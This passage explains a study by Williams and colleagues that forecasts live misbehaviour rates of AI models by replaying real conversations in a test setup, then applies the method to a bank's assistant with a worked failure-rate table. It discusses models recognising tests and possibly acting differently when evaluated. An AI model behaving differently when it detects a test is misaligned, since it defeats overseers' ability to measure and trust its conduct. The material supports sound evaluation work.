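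The new models classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as they did real ones, and far less often than they did traditional tests. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the forecasts predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts also covered, replaying predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

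The method still has serious weaknesses. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were no better overall than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model. It predicted 1.7 cases of one misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live one, such as how tools behaved. The same judge graded both sides of the comparison, so a mistake it made consistently on both would not show up. The data also left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

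The bank can use the same method on a smaller scale. Suppose it replays 1,000 recent messages before a release, then grades 1,000 live replies afterwards and finds twice as many failures. To find out why, it replays the new messages in the test setup:

| Messages | Where the new assistant answered | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| From before the release | Test setup | 2.5% |
| From after the release | Test setup | 2.7% |
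| From after the release | Live service | 5.0% |

The customers' messages have hardly changed the result, so the main difference is between the test setup and the live service. The assistant may be responding to signs of a test, but the test database may also lack accounts that cause trouble in practice. The bank should compare the tools, data and prompts in the two settings before it concludes that the assistant is recognizing tests.

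Comparing two versions by their live failure rates in different months can mislead. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than it changed from that model to the next. Replaying the same messages through both versions removes this source of error, if the old version is still available.
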